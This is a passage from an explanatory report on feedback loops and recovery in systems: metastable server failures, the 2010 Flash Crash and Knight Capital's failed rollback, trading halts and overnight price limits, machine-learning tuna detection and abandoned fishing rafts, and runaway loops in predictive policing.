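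Restarting a server carries its own risk because it empties the server's memory. Huang and Liu cleared the memory of a healthy server five times, as a restart or a model update would, and one of the five runs got stuck even without extra traffic. They recommend readmitting traffic gradually while the memory refills.

Restarting a service also requires a surviving copy of the data it needs. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that, after war damage to data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, AWS told customers it could not restore data held only at the affected sites.

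AI agents that repair computer systems often misdiagnose metastable failures. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, includes failures that continue until the agent removes a resource limit and restarts the application. Some agents found a remedy by chance, but none worked out how the trigger and the limit interacted. Others blamed an unrelated fault and never restarted anything.

### Predicting recovery time

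During an outage, engineers need to know how far to cut the load and how long recovery will take. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) calculates both from a mathematical model of the service.

The main example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for a response and retry up to three times. In a simulation, traffic rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue filled to about 100 requests and was still full 10 minutes later. At 10 requests a second, a queue of 90 takes 9 seconds to clear, so clients keep timing out and retrying while the queue is full.

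The model describes the server by two numbers, the requests in the queue and the requests waiting to be retried. Each combination is a state, and the server moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the traffic and the retry rules. The expected recovery time T from a state s follows from the states that can come next:

T(s) = (average time spent in s) + Σ p(s → s′) × T(s′)

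Here p(s → s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and T is zero once the queue is back to normal. Writing this equation for every state gives a large system of linear equations, which a computer can solve.

Without retries, the server clears 0.5 more requests a second than it receives, so a queue of 100 takes about 200 seconds to drain. With retries, the predicted time rises steeply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests. Limiting new traffic to 8 requests a second makes recovery fast again, which a simulation confirmed. That limit refuses about 16 percent of the traffic. An engineer who relied on the worst-case formula of Huang and colleagues would refuse about 74 percent, because the formula assumes that three retries can quadruple the work and so puts the safe load at 2.5 requests a second.

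The equations become numerically unreliable when recovery is very slow, so Alvaro and colleagues also use a shortcut based on the eigenvalues, or characteristic numbers, of the matrix of rates at which the server moves between states. One eigenvalue is always zero. They prove that if the server has two long-lasting states, a second eigenvalue is close to zero. Its size is roughly one divided by the expected time to leave the less persistent state, so a value of 0.001 per second corresponds to about 1,000 seconds. For a pair of linked servers based on an industrial service, the related estimate of settling time was 10 million seconds, or nearly four months.

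They also prove that a full queue in the model always drains eventually. A metastable failure in this sense is a very long delay that would end on its own, given enough time.

These results apply to the model, which uses averages instead of tracking each request. Alvaro and colleagues had to adjust the model's settings before its predictions matched the detailed simulation, for instance by raising the timeout from 9 seconds to about 10.5. They report that models of three or fewer servers reproduce many real problems. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs et al., 2025) recommends using such models to find risky settings, then checking those settings with simulators and test versions of the service.

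### Services that recover by themselves

Load shedding ends a failure but leaves the service able to fail again. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the design flaw that makes such failures possible. It measures how far each part of a system is from its goal. For a server, this distance could be the number of requests beyond what it can handle at once, and for a client, the number of its requests still waiting for an answer. A part acting alone never moves further from its own goal, but it can push another part further from its goal, as a client does when it sends a retry to a busy server. A "metastable fault" is a cycle of parts in which each can push the next further from its goal.

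Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that every metastable failure, as they define it, requires such a cycle. A design without one therefore cannot fail this way if the proof's assumptions hold. A cycle alone does not guarantee failure, because the order of events also matters. A server can escape the retry loop if it answers new requests before retries, or if clients wait longer after each failed attempt.

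A system is "metastable-fault-tolerant" if it contains such a cycle but still returns to normal after any temporary shock of a specified kind. Designers achieve this by making harmful actions provisional and postponing them until the helpful ones have restored the system. If the system recovers before the postponed actions take effect, it can cancel them.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied this to an incident at a large gaming platform. A control program used regular signals from the servers to check that enough of them were active. After some servers crashed, the others became so busy that they failed to send their signals on time. The program treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke replacements. Servers went to sleep immediately but woke slowly, so the few still active became overloaded and failed to signal on time too. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down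 even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The redesigned program delays each sleep command by more than the time it waits for a missing signal plus the time needed to wake a server. If it waits 10 seconds for a signal and waking takes 60 seconds, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. Replacements are then ready before any overloaded server stops working. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that this restores the required number of servers, provided that crashes eventually stop, commands arrive reliably and that number is enough to prevent overload. Their proof covers a simplified design, not the platform's actual software, and they call the method a "modest first step" towards use in production.

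### Where these methods stop

Brooker (2021), in a blog post on the paper by Bronson and colleagues, pointed out that health care and operations research had long known of similar failures. The loops are common outside computing, but engineers' remedies depend on being able to discard work. The sender of a dropped request can usually try again. A crowded hospital can send ambulances elsewhere, but it can't turn away the patients who are already waiting without risking harm to them.

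Even the AWS outage had effects that no restart could reverse. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. AWS could fill in the missing call statistics by 28 October, but it could not put through the calls that had failed. Engineers can recover a cloud service by dropping requests and restarting machines, but these methods have no equivalent for people or fish.

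## Trading halts, cancelled trades and a failed rollback

Stock exchanges have standing rules for stopping a harmful loop automatically and for partly undoing it afterwards. When prices move too far too fast, the exchange's computers halt trading. If the damage is already done, the exchange can cancel trades, which is a compensating action. Unlike dropping a database request, cancelling a trade can help one party at the other's expense.

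### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), outlined the events to Congress five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. The Dow Jones index, already down 3.9 percent for the day, lost another 573 points between 2:42 and 2:47 PM. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

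The loop ran through the market for E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the futures regulator wrote jointly with the SEC, describes how it worked:

1. At 2:32 PM a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against falling share prices.
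2. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought some of these contracts. They soon began selling too, largely to one another.
4. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is to sell 900. If trading firms pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, the target rises to 1,800, even though no new investor wants to buy. Something like this happened just before the low point. In 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

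CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund manager's orders were legitimate and made up less than 9 percent of the volume while the program ran. But volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when firms are reselling the same contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 PM, more than two fifths of the roughly 80,000 that long-term investors had sold in all.

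At 2:45:28 PM an automatic rule at CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute them. Buyers came back, and prices stabilised and then rose. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 PM, so it sold its last 40,000 or so contracts as prices rose. Unlike in a metastable failure, the trigger (the fund's selling) outlasted the loop of reactions among traders, which suggests that those reactions did more damage than the original order. The pause's effect is less certain than that of the remedies Huang and Liu tested on AI servers, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause.

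The pause did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had withdrawn. Schapiro described how two kinds of order could then worsen the falls. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level, so a falling price brings more selling. A stub quote is an offer to buy at a price like one cent, which a trading firm posts as a placeholder and never expects to honour. Once no serious offers remained, automatic sales went through at the stub quotes. One share opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40.

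A circuit breaker for the whole stock market already existed, but the Dow's fall of 9.2 percent was too small to trigger it. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a rule that slowed trading in a falling share. Traders disagreed about whether the slowdown attracted buyers or merely sent sell orders to other exchanges, where trading continued at full speed.

### Who lost when the exchanges cancelled trades

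That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every share trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 PM at a price at least 60 percent away from the last trade at or before 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities, according to the two regulators' final report. Schapiro's earlier count was 286 securities.

The rule left sellers just inside the threshold with large losses. If a share last traded at $40 before 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $16 but let a sale at $17 stand. The person who sold at $17 lost $23 a share if the price returned to $40. FOW reported that many trades at badly depressed prices stood.

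Cancellation could also hurt people who had bought during the crash. Suppose a trader bought that share at $15 and resold it at $35 a few minutes later. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the resale, so the trader would have to buy another share to deliver. If that share cost $40, the trader would lose $5 instead of making $20.

Trading firms told the regulators that the process for cancelling trades was not transparent. The regulators concluded that uncertainty about which trades will stand can make firms less willing to buy in a crisis. A cancellation rule can therefore weaken the recovery it is supposed to help, unless traders know the threshold for cancellation in advance.

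### Knight Capital's rollback

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading, sent millions of unwanted orders to the exchanges in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, explains what went wrong.

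The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left it on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

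In July 2012 Knight installed new code for an NYSE programme aimed at small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without limit because its counter no longer worked.

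Knight had in effect lost a balancing loop. Another part of its system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

Knight's staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too, and the router sent out even more orders.

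The old code had been harmless on these servers a week earlier because Knight was not yet receiving orders that carried the flag. By 1 August customers were sending them, so the rollback would have been safe only if Knight had also held back the flagged orders. Staff could have stopped the trading without finding the cause by disconnecting the router from the exchanges, but they had no guidance on when to do that.

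An earlier version is therefore safe only if nothing it depends on has changed since it last ran. Before rolling back, Knight would have needed to check which orders were arriving, what the flag now meant and whether the old function still worked after the 2005 change. An operator can test an earlier version by running it on current inputs with its outputs disconnected.

Knight had also staged its release over several days. This did not reveal the fault, because the flagged orders that would trigger it began only when the NYSE programme launched. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

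The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, and changing Knight's software could not reverse that.

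Knight had already suffered a smaller accident in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

### Price bands

Regulators first responded to the Flash Crash with a circuit breaker for individual shares. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that would halt trading in a share on all US exchanges for five minutes, but only after its price had moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported.

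The exchanges later replaced it with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a price band. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the version in force in 2015. For most of the day, a large company's shares could trade up to 5 percent above or below a reference price, which followed the average price over the previous five minutes. If the best offer to buy or sell stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in those shares paused everywhere for at least five minutes.

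With a reference price of $100, for example, nobody could sell below $95. If the average then fell to $97, the limit moved down to $92.15. A share could still lose a lot of value, but it fell more slowly, which gave traders time to notice the fall.

Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large price moves that quickly reversed were rarer under the bands than before individual shares had any limits. They also found some evidence that the bands worked better than the 2010 halts. These results favour the bands, although comparisons between periods cannot fully separate the effect of a rule from other changes in the market.

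### When halts got in the way

24 August 2015 was a severe test of the bands, as fears about China's economy caused heavy selling when US markets opened. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share.

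An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. This balancing loop works only when traders have current prices for both. On 24 August many NYSE shares opened late because the exchange used a partly manual opening process on volatile days. By 9:35 AM, five minutes after the normal opening, the NYSE had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to an SEC staff study reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

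Traders therefore had to guess what many baskets were worth. When an ETF itself was halted, they could not buy it even if it looked cheap. Some funds traded far below the value of their assets, as Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, noted in remarks quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

The late openings also affected the market-wide breaker, which by then paused all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7 percent. The index used Friday's closing prices for NYSE shares that had not yet opened there, so it fell at most 5.2 percent, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8 percent. The breaker did not trigger, probably because the NYSE's own safeguard had left it with out-of-date prices. The fund was back above its opening price by 9:40 AM, so a 15-minute pause might have delayed the recovery.

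The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that the SEC study blamed opening procedures and trading rules for making the day worse. The number of halts alone cannot prove this, because price swings cause halts. InvestmentNews reported that the price of a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 swung wildly even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

Gerig and Murphy studied which of 926 ETFs paused. The quarter of ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the largest drops in the number of shares on offer to buy or sell were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest drops. Of the 231 funds that paused, 180 first did so in the opening 15 minutes, when the bands were twice their usual width. A rush of selling and a shortage of buyers therefore probably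 started most of the trouble, and the halts and late openings made it harder for traders to correct the prices.

### Selling ahead of a halt

A breaker might also speed up a fall, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it would make the breaker part of a reinforcing loop.

China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known warning about trading halts. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, each time hitting the second limit within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January.

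This pattern is consistent with the magnet effect, but Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, and there was no similar market without the rule for comparison. The two limits were also unusually close together, whereas the US market-wide breaker pauses trading at declines of 7 and 13 percent and closes the market at 20 percent. The study by Hughes and colleagues does not establish whether the magnet effect occurs in US shares, because a band could reduce sharp reversals overall and still speed up selling near its edge.

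### Kill switches and trading rules in 2026

A kill switch stops one firm's orders instead of the whole market's. The main US requirement, the SEC's 2010 market access rule, makes brokers use controls that block orders that would exceed preset financial limits or that appear to be errors or duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. European Union rules more explicitly require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders.

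The US rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router failed. On the day of the accident, unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

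Even a working kill switch protects only against one firm's mistakes. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Each firm might then stay within its own limits while all of them sold at once. The Flash Crash is a partial precedent, because the programs involved had different owners and purposes but still reacted to one another. Only a market-wide rule can interrupt such a loop, and prices recover afterwards only if somebody is willing to buy.

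Finding buyers is harder at night, when fewer people trade. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that major US exchanges would start overnight sessions on 6 December 2026. A NYSE executive confirmed two days earlier that the exchange's overnight session would have 20 percent price limits, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026).

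The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out the exchanges' proposal for these limits. The limits would stay fixed from 9 PM to 4 AM, unlike the daytime bands, which move. Each share would have two reference prices, its official closing price and its last price as of 7:45 PM. It could trade from 20 percent below the lower price to 20 percent above the higher one. If the two prices were $100 and $104, the range would be $80 to $124.80.

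An exchange could also halt trading in a share that kept hitting its limits. Trading would then stay halted until at least 4 AM, when the exchanges expect more buyers and sellers. They call the overnight limits temporary and plan to replace them after studying how people trade at night.

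## Machine-guided tuna fishing and abandoned buoys

Tuna fleets fish around drifting rafts that report by satellite how much fish is beneath them, and machine learning can make these reports more accurate. Better detection might start a reinforcing loop in which fleets release more rafts, tuna become scarcer and crews rely even more on detection. The evidence for that loop is patchy. There is much better evidence that rafts stay in the sea after crews switch off their transmitters, and that some end up on reefs and beaches far from where anyone fishes for tuna.

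### How the rafts work

Tuna gather under floating objects, and biologists still debate why. The objects may help scattered fish find one another, or they may mark water where food collects. Fishing companies exploit this habit with drifting fish aggregating devices (FADs). The traditional design is a raft with netting hanging 50 to 80 metres below it, which attracts more fish and slows the drift. A ship called a purse seiner later encircles the fish with a net, and fishers call each attempt a set. Fleets release an estimated 100,000 to 150,000 rafts a year, and about a third of the world's tuna catch comes from them, according to *Global impacts of drifting fish aggregating devices on marine protected areas* (Schiller, Villaseñor-Derbez and colleagues, 2026).

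Crews used to track their rafts by radio beacon, and since the early 2000s they have used satellite buoys. Newer buoys also carry an echo sounder, a sonar that sends sound downwards and measures the echoes. *Aggregation times of tuna schools to FADs estimated by echosounder data* (Navarro-García, Precioso and colleagues, 2021) describes buoys that scan from 3 to 115 metres deep and report hourly. The buoy converts the echoes into tonnes of fish as if they all came from skipjack, a common tuna species, so other fish can distort the figure.

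TUN-AI, a machine-learning model, corrects these readings using three days of echoes, the raft's position, the time and data on ocean conditions. Precioso Garcelán, Navarro García and colleagues (2022) trained and tested it on logbook records of more than 5,000 sets and 6,000 raft launches. They treated the catch from each set as the true amount of tuna under the raft and assumed that a newly launched raft had none.

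TUN-AI is good at telling whether a raft has more than 10 tonnes of tuna beneath it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was 0.925 out of 1. The buoys' own readings scored 0.754, according to *Tuna-AI* (2021), an earlier version of the paper. The model is much worse at estimating the size of a school. When crews fished, its estimates were off by about 22 tonnes on average, while the average catch was 42 tonnes.

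The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because many of the empty rafts were new and had not yet attracted fish. Crews choose where to fish partly from the buoys' readings, so the logbooks probably contain few cases in which a buoy missed a large school. Neither paper on the model measured whether crews who used it caught more tuna.

### Evidence for the loop

| Step in the proposed loop | Evidence | Contribution of machine learning |
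|---|---|---|
| Better detection raises catches | Measured for sonar: about 10 percent more per set | Not measured |
| Higher catches lead fleets to release more rafts | Conjectured, with a plausible profit motive | Conjectured |
| More rafts change catches and tuna behaviour | Some changes in catches measured, effects on behaviour unresolved | Not measured |
| Scarcer tuna make crews depend more on detection | Conjectured | Conjectured |

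The best measurement comes from the French fleet in the Indian Ocean, which switched to sonar buoys around 2012. *Quantifying the increase in fishing efficiency* (Wain, Guéry and colleagues, 2020) compared sets at rafts whose sonar the crew could read with sets at rafts whose buoys belonged to somebody else. Sonar added 2.0 to 2.5 tonnes per set, after adjustment for ship, year, season and location. Sets were no more likely to succeed, but crews made fewer sets on schools below about 25 tonnes.

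Crews' own satellite buoys without sonar gave no clear increase in catch per set, although there were few such sets. The larger catches therefore probably came from the sonar, while satellite tracking mainly saved search time. The data end in 2017, four years before the first paper on the TUN-AI model, so TUN-AI cannot explain any of the gain.

A sonar buoy cost $1,000 to $1,500 and paid for itself in one set, which brought in extra tuna worth $2,200 to $2,800. Crews used each buoy three or four times before they lost or retired it, for a gain of roughly $5,000 to $7,000. That gave them a good reason to release more rafts, but Wain and colleagues left to future research whether sonar had contributed to the growth in raft numbers. Their data also suggest other causes of the increase in raft fishing. Five ships joined the fleet in 2014, and a catch quota on yellowfin tuna in 2017 led crews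 to fish more at rafts.

Raft fishing is known to catch more young tuna and more sharks and other unwanted animals, but its effect on tuna behaviour is harder to establish. The "ecological trap" hypothesis is that rafts hold tuna while drifting into waters that are bad for them. Navarro-García and colleagues used TUN-AI to examine buoy data from about 10,000 periods without human interference. Schools typically stayed at a raft for 3 to 9 days, which is evidence against a long-lasting trap. But the model estimates tonnage and cannot follow individual fish, so tuna could still move from one raft to the next. Schiller and colleagues describe the research on the trap as inconclusive.

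They also tested whether fleets use rafts to draw tuna out of marine reserves. The share of nearby sets that used rafts rose by 11 percentage points after the Phoenix Islands reserve opened in the central Pacific, and by 4 points around the Galápagos reserve. These increases probably reflected a regional trend, because raft fishing had not grown more strongly close to the boundaries than farther away. However, one industry interviewee said that captains sometimes release rafts at the edge of a reserve, hoping the rafts will gather fish as they drift through it.

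Nobody appears to have measured whether scarcity makes crews more dependent on detection, but better detection can hide scarcity from fishery managers. Scientists often estimate the size of a stock from how much crews catch for a given effort. Suppose a stock shrinks by 10 percent, which would lower the average catch per set from 25 to 22.5 tonnes. If sonar raises the catch by 10 percent, crews catch 24.75 tonnes per set, and the stock seems to have shrunk by only 1 percent. Managers might then allow too much fishing.

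Wain and colleagues estimate that sonar increased the French fleet's raft catch by 1.7 to 4.0 percent in each year from 2012 to 2017. They suggest subtracting about 2 tonnes per set where detailed records are missing. If crews adopt machine learning, scientists will need a new correction, and they can calculate it only if fleets record which ships used the software and when.

### When crews switch off the buoys

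A crew usually tracks a raft until it drifts out of the area where the ship can profitably fish. The company then switches off the buoy to save satellite fees. The raft keeps drifting and can still attract fish, but nobody knows where it is.

The main rule on rafts has made this problem worse. The four regional intergovernmental organisations that manage tropical tuna fisheries all limit how many active buoys each ship may have, but none explicitly limits how many rafts a ship may release. Suppose a ship has 300 active buoys, the most it is allowed, and 50 of its rafts drift out of its fishing area. It can switch off those buoys and release 50 new rafts, which leaves 350 rafts at sea but keeps the ship within its limit. One person interviewed by Schiller and colleagues said that limits had encouraged companies to do this even with rafts that might drift back.

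Switching off a buoy also removes the information a recovery crew would need, so a fishing company has to collect the raft before switching off the buoy, or at least keep the buoy transmitting until somebody else collects it. A cloud engineer, by contrast, can stop a faulty program first and repair the damage later.

*The global footprint of drifting Fish Aggregating Devices* (2025) estimates that fleets released 1.41 million buoys between 2007 and 2021. This total is partly extrapolated; for the Indian Ocean, for example, the researchers scaled up the reports of some fleets by the number of ships. The buoys drifted across at least 37 percent of the ocean's surface, and rafts or buoys ran aground in 104 maritime regions. Mongabay's *Tuna fishing devices drift through a third of oceans, harming corals, coasts* (2025) reported that the Seychelles, Somalia and French Polynesia accounted for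 43 percent of the strandings.

Counts of strandings are probably too low. *Environmental versus operational drivers of drifting FAD beaching* (Escalle, Scutt Phillips and colleagues, 2019) gave the first estimate for the western and central Pacific, more than 1,300 in 2016 and 2017. In the western Pacific, nobody knows what happened to more than 80 percent of the rafts. Schiller and colleagues found at least 6,324 strandings in 174 protected areas worldwide, but they had drift data for only about 6 percent of the world's buoys. However, some apparent strandings may be buoys that local fishers picked up and took ashore.

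It is easier to show that rafts do harm than to measure the total. Schiller and colleagues interviewed 13 people who worked with protected areas, and 12 had seen rafts break, entangle or smother coral. One compared a raft on a reef to a plough going through a field. Simulations in *Simulating drifting fish aggregating device trajectories* suggest that up to 60 percent of rafts from equatorial parts of the Pacific could reach important sea turtle habitats, though the figure was lower for the areas where fleets currently release them.

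### Closures and better rafts

The Atlantic and the western Pacific have both had seasonal closures, which ban fishing at rafts for part of the year. In February 2023 the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission voted for a closure of 72 days a year, but the European Union objected that it lacked a sound scientific basis. Enough other members also objected to stop the closure from taking effect, because a measure binds nobody if more than a third of the members object.

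A closure has drawbacks. Rafts make fishing more efficient and keep its costs and carbon emissions down, as Sustainable Fisheries UW's *What is a fish aggregating device* explains, and many small island states depend on income from the fleets. A closure also leaves existing rafts in the water, much as cutting the pollution entering a murky lake leaves what has already built up there.

Restricting where ships release rafts may cost the fleets less. Schiller and colleagues cite an estimate that banning releases in the areas that produce the most strandings would reduce the rafts' contact with protected areas by 20 to 40 percent in the Indian and Atlantic Oceans, with little effect on catches. They also suggest that regulators limit the total number of releases, which would close the loophole in the limits on active buoys.

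Fleets have improved the rafts. Designs that do not entangle animals became compulsory in all oceans by 2025, and introducing them gradually in the Indian Ocean seems to have helped reduce silky shark deaths. Fully biodegradable rafts are due in the Indian Ocean by 2028 and in the Atlantic by 2030. But compliance with earlier rules on design and labelling was only 18 percent in the Indian Ocean and 52 percent in the Atlantic. The new rules also do not cover the buoys, which contain plastic and electronics.

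### Who collects the abandoned rafts

In a programme called FAD Watch, participating companies share their buoys' positions, and local teams receive an alert when a raft approaches the coast. The teams can then intercept the raft before it hits a reef. The programme collected 109 rafts in the Seychelles in 2016 and 2017. It works only if companies keep the buoys on and local organisations have enough boats and staff.

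Fishing companies have little reason to send a ship for a raft that has left the fishing grounds. The law also treats lifting a raft out of the water as fishing, even if there are no fish under it, so a purse seiner cannot legally collect one inside a reserve that bans fishing. That leaves park staff and coastal communities to remove the rafts, and more than half of the protected-area interviewees said that removal was often impossible.

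In 2019 a team spent about $225,000 to remove 25 tonnes of plastic litter from Aldabra Atoll, a remote reserve in the Seychelles, or about $9,000 a tonne. This included all kinds of litter, so it is not a price for removing rafts, but it gives an idea of the cost because transport to remote islands is expensive whatever the cargo.

Schiller and colleagues propose a deposit that a company would pay for each buoy and get back only if it retrieved the whole raft at sea. They say the deposit should reflect the high cost of removing a stranded raft. A small deposit would fail because a company could treat it as a cheap disposal fee. The scheme would also need reliable labels, since many stranded rafts carry no mark of ownership and crews sometimes share or steal them.

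### Tuna stocks that have recovered

Overfished tuna can recover, as two bluefin stocks have. In the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, governments cut the annual catch limit from 29,500 tonnes in 2007 to 12,900 tonnes in 2011, protected young fish and shortened the fishing season. The stock grew enough for the limit to reach 36,000 tonnes in 2020. Pacific bluefin had fallen to about 2 percent of its estimated unfished level around 2010. Governments then agreed to cut the catch of small fish to half its 2002–2004 level, and by 2021 the stock had passed its rebuilding target of 20 percent, 13 years ahead of schedule.

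Fleets do not mainly catch bluefin at drifting rafts, so these recoveries are evidence for catch limits and protecting young fish but provide little evidence about limits on buoys. For species that fleets do catch at rafts, an apparent recovery can also come from better data. Scientists classified bigeye tuna in the western and central Pacific as overfished in 2014 but not in 2017, largely because new measurements had changed their estimates of how the fish grow, rather than because the number of fish had suddenly risen. The raft closure therefore did not cause the whole improvement.

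### Broader claims about AI and ecosystems

Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) argue in *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* that AI could make farms, forests and fisheries less resilient. They build on Holling's argument that managing an ecosystem for steady output weakens it. Industrial farming already produces large harvests of a few crops but reduces biodiversity. Automation pays best on large farms, so it could encourage even larger and more uniform ones.

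Galaz and colleagues reached this conclusion by reviewing earlier research and conducting two surveys. In the first, they identified 339 companies developing AI and related technology for farming, forestry and aquaculture, which shows that the technology is spreading. In the second, they searched 186 documents on AI ethics and found that these rarely mentioned the environment. Neither survey measured a loss of resilience, and they call many of the risks "tentative".

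In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) list weaker ecological and social resilience among AI's effects. Their expert assessment combines a literature review with six interviews, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. They say the interviews illustrate their framework and are not primary evidence. Only one author selected the literature, which could have introduced bias.

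Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, makes the boldest claim of the three, that AI systems built without regard to their wider consequences are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. One of the paper's examples is a drone that reduces pesticide use on each field. Most small farms cannot afford such drones, so the technology may help expand large single-crop farms, which depend heavily on pesticides. A test that looked only at individual fields would count the drone as a success. Pérez-Ortiz describes the general claim as falsifiable, but supports it with existing research rather than a new test.

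Schön and colleagues cite Galaz and colleagues, and Pérez-Ortiz cites both, so agreement among the three works is weaker support than agreement among three independent studies would be. There are few documented cases of AI damaging an ecosystem's resilience, and none of the case studies in the 2025 assessment concerns fishing.

Tuna fishing would be a good place to look for a feedback loop, because fleets already keep detailed records of buoys, rafts and catches. Researchers could compare ships before and after they adopt machine learning, as Wain and colleagues did for sonar. To test for the whole loop, they would also have to track the number of rafts released and estimate the tuna stock from data independent of the fleet's catches.

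## Predictive policing and data shaped by the model

Predictive policing software uses police records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. These records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer saw. Patrols go where past records show crime, officers record the crime they find there, and the model is retrained on the new records. This feedback loop can arise even if the forecasts don't change how much crime there is, because they change where the police look.

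### Two districts and one patrol

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents the loop as an urn model. Each recorded crime is a ball in an urn, red for district A and black for district B. Each day a ball is drawn at random, and its colour determines which district the police patrol. The ball then returns to the urn, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

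Suppose the urn starts with 60 records for A and 40 for B, and a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in either district. On average, 600 of the first 1,000 patrols go to A and find 60 crimes, while 400 go to B and find 40. The totals are now 120 and 80, so A still has 60 percent of the records. The added data makes the forecast look better supported but doesn't narrow the gap, because the number of crimes found in each district depends on the number of patrols sent there.

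In any single run, chance moves A's share up or down. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the share eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters are the starting counts, and the true crime rate does not appear in the formula. With starting counts of 60 and 40, A's final share averages 60 percent and falls between about 50 and 70 percent in 19 runs out of 20. With counts of 6 and 4, that range is about 30 to 86 percent.

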